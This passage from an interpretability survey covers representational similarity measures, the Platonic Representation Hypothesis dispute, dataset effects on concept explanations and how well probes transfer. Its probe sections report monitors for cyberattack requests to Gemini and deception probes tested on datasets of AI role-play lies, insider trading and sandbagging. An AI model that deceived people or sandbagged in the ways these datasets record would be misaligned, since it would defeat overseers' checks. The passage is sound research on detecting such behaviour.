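Finding the matching layer is only one test, and it assumes that networks with different random starts are essentially alike. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes a more general standard, that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do but not to other changes.

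The first comparison used versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. According to a weighted version of CCA, the seventh layer of one model was further from the seventh layer of another than from any other layer of its own model. The measure was therefore more sensitive to the random start than to large differences in depth.

CKA had the opposite weakness, because it missed changes that lowered a probe's accuracy. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with those that explained the least variation. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a probe for positive and negative sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would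 give 50%. The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, and weighted CCA at about 55%, when it was 75%.

The reason is clear if we rewrite the measures in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along the *i*th component of **X**, and **u**ᵢ the inputs' scores along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and **v**ⱼ be the same for **Y**. Then

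CCA = Σ (**u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)² / *p*

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (**u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

CCA gives every component the same weight, including those that are mostly noise. CKA weights components by variance, so those with the most variance largely determine the score. If a representation has two components, with variances of 10 and 1, its CKA with a copy that lacks the smaller one is 0.995, even if the missing component distinguishes praise from criticism.

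Ding and colleagues then collected thousands of representations and checked whether the ones further from the best-performing representation also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
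| Random start and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random start of the final training stage | Sentence pairs with misleading shared words | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

In the third row, similarity scores computed only on ordinary sentences still partly predicted accuracy on unusual ones. So some of the differences between random starts are real, and a measure that ignored them all would be wrong. The Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, but none worked well in the last two rows. A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), also compares the scores with differences in the networks' individual predictions.

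### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known claim based on similarity measures. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned only from images and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

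*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the original experiment, which used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model received the image and a language model received the caption, and each pair counted as one input. Huh and colleagues compared the two models' layers using the neighbour score with *k* = 10 and reported the best match. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with the vision model's. Some people took this to mean that text alone could teach a machine what it needs to know about the visual world.

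### Checking against shuffled pairs

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that two unrelated representations don't have a similarity of zero. If the activations are independent random numbers with variance 1, the squared covariances between the units of two layers add up to an average of

*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the numbers of units. CKA between unrelated layers therefore grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, the number of units per input. In this experiment, that ratio ranged from about 0.2 to 8. The neighbour score has an average of only *k*/(*n* − 1) by chance, or about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

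Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further, and more so for deeper models, because they have more pairs that could score high by chance. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more alike.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random one, and recomputed the final score, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

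*s*′ = max[(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.375, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

We can apply this calibration to the horse network and the grass network. With one photograph of each of the four scenes, a third of all possible shuffles give a CKA of 0.80 again, and the average over all shuffles is 0.33. The threshold is therefore 0.80 and the calibrated score is 0, so four images are too few to show anything. With 100 photographs of each scene, CKA would still be 0.80, but the average over shuffles would fall to 0.0025, and calibration would hardly change the score. Calibration removes chance agreement, but not agreement that arises because horses and grass occur together in the dataset.

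Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only these local neighbourhoods converge.

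### Enlarging the comparison set

Koepke and colleagues doubt that the neighbourhoods in the original experiment were local. A set of only 1,024 images may contain few other vehicles, so a photograph of a car has the same nearest neighbours in both models. With millions of images, the neighbours can differ even though both are reasonable: the nearest in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model has a caption about the same make of car.

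They kept the 1,024 original pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. With 15 million pairs, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. These scores are still far above chance, but the models agree on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so adding data doesn't automatically cause such a fall.

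The score between vision and language models remained stable when *k* grew with the collection, staying at 1% of all pairs. The original experiment also used about 1%, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original result measured agreement on broad categories. With a million pairs, better language models still scored higher with the vision model when *k* was 1% of the pairs, but no longer when *k* was 10.

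They also tested whether missing detail in the captions explains the gap by writing captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions raised agreement up to 100–250 words and then made little difference. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA. This fits the view that vision and language models share a coarse structure, because CKA depends mostly on the largest components and RSA on all the distances. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three largest components of each representation, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all of them.

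### What survives?

Gröger and colleagues conclude that local agreement survives but global agreement mostly doesn't. Koepke and colleagues say almost the reverse, that only coarse agreement survives. The results are compatible because, with so few images, what Gröger's team calls a local neighbourhood is what Koepke's team calls a broad category. The teams still disagree about whether the data supports any form of convergence.

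Two later papers argue that the choice of measure explains much of the dispute. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the neighbour score covers only close neighbours and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and uses distances. To separate these two differences, they compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length. This measure covers the whole arrangement but counts only which pairs of inputs are directly connected. After calibration, the overlap between trees also rose with model size. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement fell for both neighbours and trees, to about 6% of its original level under one fairly strict requirement, and the trend with model size weakened. On their account, models agree on which things are related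 but agree much less on how closely related they are.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question part of this. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1 and is weak evidence of global agreement.

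Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can remove a trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold for the best match, and it may not be the pair with the most real agreement. In the LLaMA family, which had only three sizes, calibrating the best match changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed. When they chose middle or final layers in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families tested. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

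Their results also support part of Koepke and colleagues' argument. With *k* fixed, a larger collection tests finer distinctions, so some fall in the score is expected. But the size of the fall depends on the models. As the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it hardly changed for language models that differed only in their random start. More worryingly, normalising the activations differently reversed the trend with model size in one model family, for both CKA and the neighbour score. Conclusions about convergence should therefore not depend on a single processing method.

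It is also unclear whether the trend continues in newer models. When Koepke and colleagues measured language models' capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, they found that alignment levels off in recent models, although the trend partly continues on tests closer to predicting text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

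*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, networks trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. Each kind of data must describe the same finite world without losing information, training must reach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from rotation. Real captions don't meet the first condition, since one caption can fit many images.

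The most direct evidence that two networks share structure comes from comparing what their representations do rather than how they arrange inputs. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word or, in an image classifier, to predict the corresponding class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. Rotating a word's direction from a text-only model into a model that describes images, then adding it to one region of an image, changed which object the second model reported there. The two models therefore share enough structure for a direction from one to work in the other, which a similarity score alone can't establish.

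### What a similarity score implies about decoding

If two representations are alike, we might expect probes to read the same things from both. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out when this is true. Let **z** be a list with one target value for each input, such as 1 for images with horses and −1 for the others. For each network, find the weights **w** or **v** that make the readout **Xw** or **Yv** match **z** as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The dot product of the two readouts measures how far they agree. If we average it over random targets, we get

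CKA = E[**Xw** · **Yv**] / √(E[**Xw** · **Xw**] · E[**Yv** · **Yv**])

CKA is thus the average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two networks when large weights are penalised. Penalising large readouts instead gives CCA. This difference explains why CKA and CCA give different scores for the two networks in which one unit is ten times as strong as the other. With a penalty on large weights, the readout relies mainly on grass in one network and on horses in the other, so CKA is low. Without that penalty, a linear probe can read both properties equally well from either network, and CCA is 1. A low CKA score therefore doesn't imply that the networks contain different information, or even that a linear probe would find different information in them.

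The horse unit labels horses perfectly, so CKA between the network with only a horse unit and the one with only a grass unit is also the share of the variation in the horse label that a linear readout of the grass unit can explain. This share is 80% on the small set and 2% on the full set.

With more units, CKA is an average over all possible targets, most of which nobody would want to decode. It can be high even if the property we care about is readable from only one of the networks, as with the sentiment probe on BERT. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which the two networks agree most and least, which would show how far agreement on a particular target can be from the average. The Procrustes distance is stricter than the average. If it is small, after suitable normalisation, the average difference between the readouts must also be small. But the average difference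 can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the difference between the representations is spread over many dimensions.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in experiments. As its measure of representational similarity approached 1, the probability that two networks were about equally accurate also approached 1. But networks were often about equally accurate even when their representations had little in common, because a task needs only some of the information in a representation.

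Comparing one concept at a time avoids the problem of averaging. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) split one image network's activations for many image patches into a small number of recurring patterns. For each pattern, they fitted a linear readout that predicts its strength in every patch from a second network's activations. In one comparison, both networks represented the sky behind a blue jay, but only one represented the bird's tail well. The researchers then replaced the real strengths with the predicted ones to test whether the difference affected the first network's decisions.

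Two networks can match on the patches where a pattern is strongest and still differ on all the others, so Kondapaneni and colleagues also show the patches for which the prediction was much too high or much too low.

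## How much of the answer comes from the choice of dataset?

The inputs researchers choose can heavily affect both how similar two networks appear and how a single network is described. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains one image classifier twice, using a different collection of labelled photographs each time. The classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The two collections are ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are part of the merged collection that Bau and colleagues used to name units.

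### One network explained twice

Ramaswamy and colleagues first named units by their overlap with labelled image regions from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. In the network's second-to-last layer, 123 units passed the usual overlap threshold of 0.04 with both datasets. About half of them (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix) got very different names. One unit, for example, was named a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The other units got the same or similar names, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

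A polysemantic unit might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their names. But their check can easily miss such units, because a concept that is rare in a collection can't get a high score there. If a unit marks 0.5% of the total image area and horses cover 0.01% of it, the intersection over union is at most 0.02, even if the unit marks every horse. Some concepts are much rarer in one collection than in the other, such as dogs, which appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

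Concept vectors also changed with the collection. For 32 concepts, the researchers fitted one vector on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well in the collection they came from, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078.

That figure may exaggerate the disagreement. Ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether one vector works on the data used to find another, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found for truth probes. Scoring each vector on the other collection would be a more direct test.

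The photographs also differ. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the network's "cornfield" predictions as a weighted sum of labelled concepts, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The position of a concept in the images can matter too. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors on artificial images with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and the vectors also separated new striped images by which side the stripes were on.

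Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they offer a way to check the resemblance. They kept the network's features, retrained only its last layer on each dataset to imitate the original network's predictions, and counted how often the retrained and original versions agreed on new images. Agreement was 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation that uses only the labelled concepts draws on less information than the full features contain, so these figures are rough upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour it can explain.

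Their advice has a drawback. If nearly all the horses in the training data stand on grass, a collection that resembles that data will have the same spurious correlation. Such a collection can show what a unit responds to in ordinary use, but finding out whether the unit responds to horses or to grass takes unusual images, such as the horse on sand and the empty meadow in the invented example.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

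Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by pointing to toilets and showers assumes that the network can recognise toilets and showers at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each concept on an image network's features. They measured average precision, which is high if the true examples rank above the others, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for scenes such as bathrooms. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for characteristics of the birds and 65.9% for the species.

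The score for bathrooms was 43.3%. The five most important concepts in the explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A vector for "screen door" may represent the rooms in which screen doors appear, and the network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first finding screen doors.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. Training could adjust every layer of the scene classifier, while each concept got only a linear classifier on fixed features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Some concepts may therefore seem hard to learn only because there were too few examples of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a class only with concepts that are easier to learn than the class itself, but they add that this doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

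### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

With language models, the question is usually whether a probe trained on one dataset still works on another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones where the request came before, after or in the middle of large amounts of harmless code.

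The simplest probe computes a linear score for every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt with 100 tokens of each kind, the average is 2, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at −0.999. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and training determines which tokens count most. The team also built a version that computes this weighted average over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

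| Probe | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, highest window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The window probe worked on long prompts without having trained on any, so the activations still contained the information it needed. The simpler probes failed because of how they combined the tokens, and partly because the team had set the alarm thresholds on short prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts.

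Fixing one distribution shift doesn't fix the others. The window probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and no probe was best on every test set.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to rate essays by language learners on the European scale from A1 (beginner) upwards. They used nine collections of essays in seven languages and measured agreement with the official ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same collections, but 0.379 on a collection left out of training.

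A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of their advantage disappeared on the left-out collections. A probe can predict an essay's level fairly well just by identifying its collection, because 775 of the 806 Italian essays are at levels A2 or B1, while three quarters of the essays in one English collection are at B2 or above. The left-out collections also differed in topic, in how people had rated the essays, and usually in language, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop.

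Probes for deception can lose even more performance when the dataset changes. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has released three datasets of honest and deceptive answers. One involves role-playing, one insider trading, and one deliberately poor performance on tests, known as sandbagging. In five open models with one to nine billion weights, probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. When they were tested on the other datasets, the average across all 30 combinations was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. A larger model had written all the answers, so none of the deception came from the models being probed. Apollo's own probes for that larger model had done much better, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

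### How a probe can do worse than guessing

Role-playing probes had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on the sandbagging dataset in all five models, meaning they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) explains such reversals using red and blue squares and circles. For each colour, the difference between the average square and the average circle gives a direction for shape. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the red and blue directions. If α is 1, a probe fitted on the red shapes also has the right direction for the blue ones. If α is 0, it can't separate the blue averages, and if α is negative, it ranks them in the wrong order.

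In the invented example, the difference of means for horses in the small set was (2, 2). For the two remaining images, the horse on sand and the empty meadow, it is (2, 0) − (0, 3) = (2, −3), and the cosine between the two directions is about −0.2. The vector from the small set classified that set perfectly, but it scores the meadow above the horse on sand, so its AUROC on this pair is 0.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar reversal for probes that distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another question set, HaluEval. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was there, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one learned from TruthfulQA. Flipping the sign of a reversed probe would help, but we need labelled examples from the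 new dataset to know that it needs flipping.

### Cases where transfer held

Some probes carry over well to new datasets. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict, while a model was still reasoning, whether the model would reach the right answer. A probe trained on school-level maths problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. A probe trained on olympiad problems did slightly worse on school-level ones but still beat every baseline.

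*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) added an untrained network as a control. It fitted probes for the positions of animals in images of one visual style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and real positions was about 0.76 for the trained network and zero or negative for the untrained one. Across all the properties probed, the trained network's lead over the untrained one was larger on the new style than on the original. Testing on a new style can therefore reveal when a probe relies only on information that random layers preserve.

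Successful transfer to a new dataset can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers. If lies differ from honest answers in the same superficial way in all three datasets, transfer between them isn't evidence that the probe detects lying.

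For truthfulness in general, the findings conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often fail on other tasks and concluded that there is no universal direction for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that two probes can fail on each other's data even if a shared direction exists, because neither dataset is enough to find it. In its experiments, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of statement, including definitions, logic and fiction, worked on the others. But these probes did little better than chance at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, but its training data included examples of every kind it was tested on.

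Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested probes on tasks they had never seen. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on that dataset and 54% on others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70%. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples. This is good evidence for some signal shared across tasks, but the signal is too weak for a reliable lie detector.

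Better-designed labels can also help. To stop probes from relying on features such as answer length, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether that word was accurate. Each type of answer was paired with an accurate word as often as an inaccurate one, so neither the answer nor the added word alone indicated the correct label.

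They trained both kinds of probe on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six combinations of model and test set, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74. On the original questions, ordinary probes did better in two of the three models, as we would expect if they were using shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Nonlinear probes usually beat linear ones, but that could be a side effect of the design, because whether the word is accurate depends on a combination of two facts, as in "horse or grass but not both".

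The answer also depends on the text around the examples. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic problem transferred only weakly to factual statements. When the prompt instructed the model to judge whether each statement was true, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.96.

### Why some concepts need more examples

Researchers often have a language model write the training examples for a probe. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many such examples probes need for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets, each containing one kind of text. For high stakes, these were chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues,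 and requests to use software tools.

Four language models wrote about 600 labelled conversations per concept, once from a general description and once from a detailed one that listed the kinds. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random selections for each size, and fitted a curve to the AUROC on each test set:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*))

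Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* the starting level, *U* the level the curve approaches and *k* its steepness. When *n* equals *m*, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its total gain. The median *m* was 22 for both high stakes and harmful replies, and 164 for instructions. The concept and the test set together explained 42–45% of the variation in *m* on a logarithmic scale. The generating model, the network under study and the level of detail in the description explained less than 10%.

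Instructions might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. To find out which, Checkervarty made three training sets for each test set. One contained only conversations of the same kind as the test set, one contained all kinds, and one contained every kind except the test set's. The table shows the medians. The ratio column gives the median of the individual ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two columns before it.

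| Concept and source of examples | *m*, same kind only | *m*, all kinds mixed | Ratio | Share of the gain without the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 |
| Instructions, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 |
| Harmful replies, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Harmful replies, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| High stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| High stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 |

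With examples of the right kind, all three concepts needed between 7 and 17 examples. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that ten examples per dataset are enough. If examples of one kind of instruction failure were no use for detecting the other five, only one example in six of a mixed set would be useful, and the mixed set would have to be six times as large. The measured ratios were close to 6. Training a probe to spot unjustified refusals apparently does little to help it spot replies that answer an earlier question instead of the latest one. For high stakes, examples from almost any kind of conversation could replace those from another. The poor substitution between kinds of instruction failure explained 79% of the difference in *m* between instructions and the other two concepts with generated examples, and 66% with real ones.

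The angles between directions would not have predicted this result. The average directions for the different kinds were about as close to perpendicular for high stakes as for instructions, but only the high-stakes kinds could replace one another. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 0.078 for concept vectors from two image collections.

The study covers only three concepts, and about a third of the fitted curves leave *m* uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

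### A transfer test for your own data

Checkervarty also describes a quick test that doesn't need learning curves or data from where the probe will run. A researcher lists the *K* kinds of input that the concept covers, collects or generates labelled examples of each, and records the kind of every example. They then train a probe on one kind, measure its AUROC on each of the others, and repeat this for every kind. The transfer score *T* is the average of these AUROCs. For real examples, the median was 0.87 for high stakes, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instructions.

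If *T* is close to 1, one kind can stand in for the rest. If it is close to 0.5, the training set needs enough examples of every kind. A straight line between these extremes estimates how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of a single kind:

ratio ≈ 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

For instructions, *K* is 6 and *T* is 0.59, so the ratio is about 5.1. Multiplying this by the 17 examples needed for a single kind gives 87; the measured value was 75. The estimated ratio was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 test sets with real examples, but for only 8 of the 13 with generated examples.

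We can split the invented example into two groups, with images A to D in the first and the horse on sand and the meadow in the second. The difference of means from the first group had an AUROC of 0 on the second. The difference of means from the second group, (2, −3), ranks a horse above a street in only one of the first group's four pairs, an AUROC of 0.25. Both scores are below 0.5, so the training set needs both groups.

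Generated examples tend to make *T* look too high. For high stakes, *T* was 0.98 when the probes were trained and tested on generated conversations, but 0.80 when the same probes were tested on the real test sets. Examples from the same generator may share a style that makes transfer between them easier. Running the same test on a text-only classifier can help reveal this.

A stricter test changes how well the suspected shortcut predicts the label. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) trains concept directions on data in which the setting strongly predicts the label, then tests them on data in which that link is weakened, removed or reversed. It keeps the share of positive examples the same.

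### What generated examples can and cannot supply

A language model can generate as many examples as we like, but adding more of the same sort eventually stops improving a probe. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 as the number of examples grew. Probes trained on generated examples of the right kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, with the lowest limit for instructions.

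Describing the task in more detail improved the results more than adding examples did. For instructions, the detailed descriptions raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generating models. For harmful replies, the general description worked well, and the detailed one added at most 0.03. No generating model was best in every case. With detailed descriptions, Llama 3.3 70B's conversations worked best in small training sets for instructions and high stakes, but they were the worst for harmful replies at nearly every size.

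Generated images raise similar problems for concept vectors. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) used an image generator, prompted with only the concept's name, to make 200 pictures for each of several concepts, including "sky" and "arches". Someone still had to remove errors by hand. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares generated concept images with real ones in four ways, including whether they produce similar representations, and concludes that open questions remain about using generated images.

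Generating images is most useful for combinations that are rare in existing collections. To check a proposed name for a unit, *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) uses a language model to write pairs of captions. One caption includes the concept but leaves out a closely related one, and the other does the opposite. An image generator then turns the captions into pictures. The same approach could produce a horse on sand or a meadow without a horse. But someone first has to suspect that grass matters, because an image generator given only the word "horse" may well put the horse in a field.

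### What diversity means for each family of methods

A probe's training set should cover every kind of input the probe will be used on, in both its positive and negative examples. The Gemini team included harmless questions about computer security among its negatives because a probe could otherwise react to the topic instead of the intent. *T* can show which kinds of input are safe to leave out.

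Computing a concept vector requires examples in which the concept varies independently of whatever usually accompanies it. If a vector for "horse" also represents grass because the horses were photographed in fields, adding a thousand more such photographs would make the vector more stable but wouldn't remove the grass component. Adding a few photographs of horses on sand and some of empty fields would help separate the two.

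Example search works better with several very different datasets. The BERT neuron whose top sentences changed topic with the dataset would have seemed to have one clear meaning if only one dataset had been searched. If a program assigns the names, the labels have to be varied too.

For feature synthesis, diversity means building several images that differ from each other, and then testing the resulting idea on varied real inputs.

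When researchers compare two representations, the inputs should differ in the property being studied. For example, testing whether two networks both represent dog breeds requires images of many dogs of different breeds in similar surroundings. Adding images of cars and buildings would make the dataset more varied but wouldn't help answer that question.

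## What happens when labels are wrong, vague or scarce?

Probes and concept vectors depend on labels as well as inputs. Suppose someone labels the empty meadow in the full set as a horse. The four images labelled "horse" now average (1.5, 2) and the other two average (0, 0.5), so the difference of means is (1.5, 1.5) instead of the (2, 1/3) given by the correct labels. The one wrong label gives grass as much weight as horses, as the small set did.

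Testing the vector on the same labels wouldn't reveal the mistake. The vector scores the four images labeled "horse" between 3 and 7.5 and the two streets at 0 and 1.5, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. But it scores the meadow at 4.5, higher than the horse on sand at 3.

### Random and systematic errors

The effect of wrong labels depends on which images they fall on. Suppose we have 100 photographs of each of the six scenes, and 100 of the 600 labels are wrong. If every error is on a meadow, the difference of means is (1.5, 1.5) again. If the errors are spread evenly over the scenes, it is about (1.33, 0.22), which is shorter than the correct vector but points in exactly the same direction. In general, if every label has the same probability ε of being wrong and the two classes are equally common, the difference of means in a large dataset is about

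(1 − 2ε)(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀)

Random errors move the two averages closer together, so we need more examples to estimate the direction equally well. At ε = 0.5 the averages coincide, and there is no direction to estimate. Random errors cancel out only in large datasets. In a set of six images, one random error can mislabel the meadow image and turn the vector as far as a systematic error would.

Errors in the test labels also distort a probe's score. If a random 10% of them are wrong, even a perfect probe scores only about 90%. Systematic errors are worse because they can give the wrong probe a higher score than the right one. If the meadow is labelled as a horse, a probe that reads only the horse unit gets five of the six labels right, while the vector (1.5, 1.5) can get all six.

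### What a truth label records

A label can also be correct but describe something other than what we want to detect. The main example is truth probes, which researchers usually fit on simple statements, such as "The city of Beijing is in China", labeled true or false. Researchers often want to know whether the network believes a statement, but the labels record whether it is true. This mismatch only adds noise to the probe if the network has a few scattered facts wrong, but it is systematic if the network has picked up common misconceptions.

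The people who write the labels can have misconceptions as well. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024), a blog post, points out that training on labelled data makes a probe more likely to predict what people would call correct. The post compares about 1,500 probes on the model Llama-2-13b-chat, made with eight methods and 18 datasets. When tested on a new dataset, 36% of the probes from the middle and late layers reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on it. That threshold is lenient. If the best probe for a yes-or-no dataset is right only 60% of the time, guessing, which is right half the time, reaches 83% of its accuracy. Methods that used labels generally did better than methods that didn't.

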